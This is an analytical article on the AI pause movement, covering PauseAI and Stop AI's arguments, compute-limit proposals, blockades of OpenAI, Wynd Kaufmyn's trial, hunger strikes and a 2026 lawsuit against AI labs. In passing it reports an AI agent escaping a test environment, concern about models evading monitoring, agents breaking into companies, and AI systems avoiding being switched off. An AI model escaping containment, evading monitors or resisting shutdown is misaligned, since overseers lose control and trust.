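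Requiring every person's consent before imposing a risk on them would block almost all large technologies. PauseAI's demand for democratic control implies that a majority's consent is enough, so PauseAI would have to accept a majority vote to take the risk.

People also want AI slowed down for many reasons besides extinction. Some of PauseAI's harshest critics share its fear of extinction but say that an alliance with artists, privacy campaigners and copyright holders will end up pushing for image-generator rules that do nothing about superintelligence. They also think that PauseAI is copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it, and that chants calling lab leaders reckless make insiders who work on AI policy look less serious. Supporters answer that small, well-informed groups have achieved little by warning about pandemics and other dangers for years, and that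 a demand as simple as a pause is hard to distort. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) adds that a movement has to exist before a sudden political opportunity comes along. The growth of the London protests after September's warnings fits this last argument, but no lab has yet stopped because of a protest.

### Whether stopping would lower the risk

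The labs usually reply that a company that stopped alone would fall behind a less careful one. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this. Constantin reported that President Trump, when asked about extinction in September, said he had no concerns about it and was also worried about losing the race.

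Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking he could imagine Altman and Hassabis thinking "rather me than somebody else". He could understand people who accept some risk because they expect things to go well, but he objected that a handful of them are deciding for all of humanity. He was more baffled by Elon Musk, who said he would press a button to pause AI if he had one, and then started another AI company.

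Someone who says "Rather me than somebody else" is answering the third premise by claiming that one company's restraint would not make anyone safer. This does not answer the second premise, because if gambling with strangers' lives is wrong, it is still wrong when others do it too. Even if they agree on every probability, a researcher who cares only about the final odds can accept the excuse, while a protester who thinks people have a right not to be gambled with will reject it.

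PauseAI accepts most of what the labs say about competition. Its *Theory of Change* says the group does not expect any single company or country to pause, and concludes that the world needs a treaty. The conditional promise PauseAI wants from lab leaders fits this view, and competition is no good excuse for withholding it. Hassabis has said he would in principle support an internationally agreed pause.

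Others have since moved some way towards this. Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside each lab, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He writes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. So he accepts the third premise for a slowdown today but rejects it for 2023, when PauseAI began making its demand.

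On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If no lab could show adequate safeguards, the limit would act as a pause. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A lab can evidently pause alone for a while, since OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

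Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of writing. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was eager to collaborate on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in perplexity. First, it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, labs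 could make the score look worse without weakening the model. Third, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is likelier to produce misbehaviour. He would also track overall ability after training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A treaty would have the same problem. PauseAI's 2024 proposal set the limit at 10^25 training operations, a trillion parameters, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. A cap on total training operations would at least count reinforcement learning, but like Stop AI's cap, it would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Labs could also get around it by letting a finished model spend longer on each answer.

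A badly designed pause could make things worse. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* acknowledges that a pause in one country might let others catch up, and that putting all development in a single organisation, which PauseAI does not propose, could make a takeover easier. Critics add that independent researchers would keep improving algorithms while the big companies paused, so the first training run afterwards could bring a sudden jump in capability. PauseAI expects training to become possible on home computers eventually. In the long term, it would consider limits on better chips and on publishing more efficient training methods, enforced the way governments enforce bans on illegal pornography. A pause of a year or two would probably not need these limits, but a pause of several decades might. That would mean more control over research than most people who tell pollsters AI is moving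 too fast probably have in mind.

### How much safety is enough

Stop AI is right that no experiment could prove an AGI permanently safe, but the same is true of everything else. No trial can show that a vaccine will never have a delayed side effect, and a bridge that has stood for a century could fall tomorrow. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Meindertsma for Clearer Thinking, pointed out that even a flashlight can't be proven safe, because someone could use it to kill.

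Stop AI could limit its standard to technologies whose failure would be final. This would allow vaccines and bridges, but it would still rule out some research on viruses, and it would have ruled out the Large Hadron Collider. Before the collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could not test this safely in advance, but they pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Good evidence of safety can therefore come from sources other than testing the machine itself. Nobody has comparable evidence for AGI, which is a reason to wait, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever find it.

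A permanent ban would fail the same test, because no experiment could show that it would last forever or that humanity would survive other dangers without AGI's help. PauseAI admits the second problem when it discusses a pause that never ends.

Stop AI's members sometimes make the stronger claim that controlling an AGI is impossible. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* says its author has never claimed to have a mathematical proof, but that a researcher he works with has reasoned in formal notation that AGI cannot stay safe and will lead to extinction. If control is impossible, a permanent ban follows easily. But the lack of a proof that AGI can be safe is not evidence that control is impossible, and the low medians in the 2023 survey suggest that most AI researchers did not believe it was.

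PauseAI would lift its pause for AI that is "provably safe", which Meindertsma explained as a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. He then said he had no idea how to build such a system, did not know exactly how to define one, and was not convinced it was possible. He suggested that it might be enough if an AI could not escape human control, and that experts could work out the standard. He defended the vagueness by arguing that people can undo a pause but not a superintelligence. That is a good reason to pause before every detail is settled. But PauseAI's own safeguard against an endless pause is to state clearly when development should resume, and it has not managed to do so.

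Others who want a halt have a different end in mind. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests gaining time until biotechnology can make human researchers smart enough to solve the problem.

Aviation regulators tell manufacturers that a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion hours of flight. PauseAI has no equivalent numerical limit, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody could work out whether an AI system met one. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would be easier to check.

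## Blockades, hunger strikes and the courts

Stop AI's members openly break the law and accept arrest because they think lawful campaigning, which PauseAI keeps to, is too slow on its own. Before they chained OpenAI's doors shut in February 2025, Sam Kirchner said through a bullhorn that the company should not exist if it was trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, later told reporters that she and her fellow defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. She asked the reporters what they would do if they believed this, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

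Her argument depends on how soon a disaster might come as much as on how likely it is. Someone who expects one in thirty years has time for elections and a treaty. But the 19% that Stop AI quotes has no deadline, and even Hubinger's estimate was for a decade. The group takes its short timeline from predictions of when AGI will arrive, such as Elon Musk's in November 2023 that AI would be smarter than any human in under three years. Stop AI accepts that these predictions may be wrong, but argues that no harm is done if AGI takes longer than expected, whereas it will be too late if AGI comes soon and nobody has acted. That is a good reason to act early, but it justifies breaking the law only if doing so makes a ban more likely.

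### The 3.5% plan

Stop AI's plan to win over 3.5% of the population rests on work by Erica Chenoweth. With Maria Stephan, Chenoweth compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to topple a government, drive out an occupying power or break away from a state. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns had failed when 3.5% of the population took an active part at its peak.

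In a 2020 paper on the rule, Chenoweth cautioned that two campaigns had failed despite passing the threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011, and that most successful campaigns never reached it. Chenoweth added that the figure describes past movements and does not show what will work for a new one, and that organisation and momentum probably matter as much as numbers. A huge crowd may also be a sign that a government was already losing power. None of the campaigns was trying to shut down an industry.

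The San Francisco march of March 2026 drew nearly 200 people, but Stop AI needs 12 million in the United States. If the crowd doubled every year, it would take 16 years to reach that number, far longer than Kaufmyn thinks humanity may have. Britain's target would be about 2.4 million, and the largest London march drew 1,000.

Stop AI has a second theory that needs far fewer people. It argues in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. It cites Just Stop Oil, whose demand for an end to new British oil and gas licences became government policy with much less than 1% of the population on the streets. But Labour had put the policy in its manifesto before winning the 2024 election, and it is hard to say how much the roadblocks contributed. Blockading offices is also a poor way to interrupt AI training, which runs on computers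 elsewhere. The blockades so far make more sense as a way to get attention, which is how Guido Reichstadter defended them to KQED.

### The blockades

Stop AI says its members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building on 3rd Street in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter, and the group said the two would plead necessity, "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

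While those charges were pending, the group went back to 3rd Street. On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter told the crowd they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked the front doors with a steel chain and sat down in front of them with Kaufmyn and others. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*. When they refused, the officers cited them and cut the chain.

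Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The defendants did not deny what they had done, and told KQED they were going to trial to publicise their cause. In December 2025, as the trial approached, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away, and he was held in jail without bail.

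More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* for the local news site Mission Local. Police handcuffed at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

### Whether the risk could excuse a blockade

Necessity is a defence for people who admit the act. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, reasonably believed that the act was necessary, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. She must prove every element, but only on the balance of probabilities.

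On 30 April 2026, a California appeal court applied the test for the necessity defense to a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, who had led groups onto poultry farms to remove birds he thought were suffering. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, explains that the judges saw no real emergency because the activists had prepared well in advance, hiring a vet and taking legal advice. The defendant had also not used a state procedure for reporting animal cruelty.

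Stop AI has the same difficulty with the **emergency**. Before its members chained the doors, they had spent months on blockades and had announced a necessity defence for the earlier ones. Reichstadter answers that the companies are pushing everyone towards a cliff edge and nobody knows how close it is. If an AI could escape human control long before it killed anyone, the last chance to act might come early and without warning. A danger can also be an emergency when its probability is well below one half, since nobody would wait until a child was probably inside a hot car before breaking the window. But a court would still want to know why 22 February was an emergency when the day before was not.

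The police had offered the protesters a **legal alternative** a few feet away. The protesters could reply that chanting on the pavement doesn't stop anyone from building AGI, and that no official handles complaints about extinction as one does complaints about cruelty to chickens. The lack of such an official is a real difference from the farm case. But they could still lobby, campaign for a new law or sue, and a court is unlikely to accept that these options don't exist merely because they are slow.

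The requirement to cause **no greater danger** is the easiest to meet, because chaining the door of a closed office creates trivial danger compared with the death of everyone on Earth. But since the office was closed, chaining it prevented very little, which makes it harder to show that the act was necessary.

The risk figures help most in showing reasonable belief. A defendant who can quote the head of the company she blockaded does not seem irrational for thinking that AI might kill everyone. But she also has to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary to prevent this, and no survey of AI researchers covered that question. Stop AI also concedes in its own proposal that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either" but is worth trying, which does not help her case.

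The farm ruling did leave activists a possible defense. The judges held that someone who sincerely but wrongly believes that necessity makes a trespass legal may lack the specific intent that some crimes require. They reversed two of the convictions because the jury had no chance to consider this. One of Kaufmyn's charges, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, requires specific intent. The farm activist, though, had written opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor to support his good faith. The ruling would not help anyone charged simply with refusing to leave private property.

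### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI wanted Sam Altman as a witness. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash it. On 21 November a judge left the decision to whoever would preside over the trial, and the court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued if the judge allowed a necessity defence, but there is no sign that Altman testified.

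In 2026, Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to go on trial in San Francisco. The group had predicted that a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction for the first time in history. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI the same year, however, the federal judge made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Kaufmyn's jury did hear about them. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness for the defence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. It is less clear whether the judge, Michael Begert, told the jurors they could acquit her on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests he did. The district attorney, Brooke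 Jenkins, said the jurors had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end", but she could have said the same of any protester's conviction.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. She said the verdict surprised her after hearing Russell's testimony, and that it "made me disappointed in humans". Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because California counts each day in jail as two. The maximum was a year, and before the trial she had guessed she would get about 30 days. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Neither she nor Kaufmyn seems to have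 announced an appeal against the convictions.

Kaufmyn, by then 69, went to jail on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had already spent time in jail awaiting trial, so Kaufmyn is better described as the first to serve a sentence for it. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights organisation and called for the protection of peaceful protest. Jenkins's office would say that the police did protect peaceful protest, because they offered to let the protesters use the pavement.

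Neither of the other two cases has a reported verdict. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and the court issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter was free again by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and stood beside her at a press conference.

Her conviction is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If Begert did not let the jurors consider the necessity defense, they only had to decide whether she trespassed and refused to leave. If he did, they could all have believed Russell's testimony and still convicted her because she could have protested on the pavement. Some of the protesters' supporters hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors, but a jury's acquittal sets no precedent, and the police could still have carried them away.

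### Hunger strikes

In 2022 Reichstadter went without food for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's office over climate change, and later that year he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to UnHerd. In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

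His strike inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi made a smaller demand: he wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading labs did the same. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi gave up within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. A second striker, Denys Sheremet, carried on for a time, but they did not get the promise.

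Elliot Callender, 22, started fasting outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that his main demand is for the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system gets better at making the next. But he published eight conditions, listed by TechSpot, and would end the fast if any one of them were met. Some are sweeping, such as a ratified treaty to halt AI research, or Anthropic halting its own and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Others are personal: he would stop if his health fell below limits he had set himself, or if he found a better use for his time.

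The warning label is the easiest demand for Anthropic to meet. Under the heading "AI might kill everyone", the company would have to explain why gathering resources or avoiding being switched off might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, and how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction. Anthropic has already told investors about existential risks in its prospectus, so Callender is mostly asking it to tell its customers too. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that he was on the tenth day of his hunger strike on 2 December, so Anthropic had evidently not agreed by then. He said he could last 40 days or more, and that if Anthropic put up the label he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

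### The fear of violence

In its proposal, Stop AI promises, "We will never turn violent", and says it will condemn anyone who does. Late in 2025 the group expelled one of its founders, Kirchner, after he allegedly hit another member in an argument about how to run the organisation. He then disappeared, and his colleagues alerted the police and OpenAI because they were afraid of what he might do. On 21 November, the day he missed his hearing, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed came from him. The next day, Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of companies building superintelligence, and that it still cared about him.

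No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. When Kaufmyn's trial began, she asked him on camera at her press conference to get in touch. The episode is worrying because a man who helped to found a non-violent group had frightened the people who knew him best. But they did what the pledge implies and went to the police, although doing so was bound to damage the group. Matthew Hall, who took over as interim leader, still described Stop AI as non-violent when he spoke to KALW (2025) that month.

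In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas on suspicion of attacking Altman's home. They found him outside OpenAI's headquarters, allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning that AI would make humanity extinct, according to Fortune (2026), and some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attack. The manifesto is evidence that he shared a fear with PauseAI and Stop AI, but that does not make either group responsible for what he is accused of.

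Critics argue more broadly that anyone who believes a company is about to kill everyone can justify almost anything to themselves. Stop AI's slogans make this worse by presenting a disputed probability as a certainty. Techdirt quotes "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". The necessity argument has a similar weakness, because if a large enough harm excuses chaining a door, it is unclear why it wouldn't excuse something worse.

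Stop AI answers, citing Chenoweth, that violence does not work. This is a practical reason rather than a moral one, so it might not restrain somebody who believed that violence does work. It is still a strong reason, because an attack on one executive would leave every lab running and would repel the millions of people the group needs. It is also hard to see how the protesters could stop talking about extinction when the heads of the labs have signed a statement about it. They could at least keep the word "might" on their placards, as Callender does in his proposed label.

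### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund want the court to block the companies from developing their AI models. They allege that the companies knowingly created a technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity and, like Stop AI, point out that executives have warned of such risks for years.

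The plaintiffs have some advantages over Kaufmyn. They do not have to excuse a crime, and they can use the executives' words more directly. Kaufmyn's lawyer needed Altman in the witness box because OpenAI was not a party to her case. In a civil suit, plaintiffs can generally use a defendant company's own statements against it without calling the person who made them. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) also mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks rather than extinction. These harms should be easier to prove, especially now that AI agents have broken into real companies.

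The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies are violating some legal duty, because a judge cannot halt an industry just because it is dangerous. Judges also weigh the financial cost to defendants before ordering them to stop, and here that cost would be enormous. The suit was barely three weeks old at the start of December, and a case of this size usually takes years.
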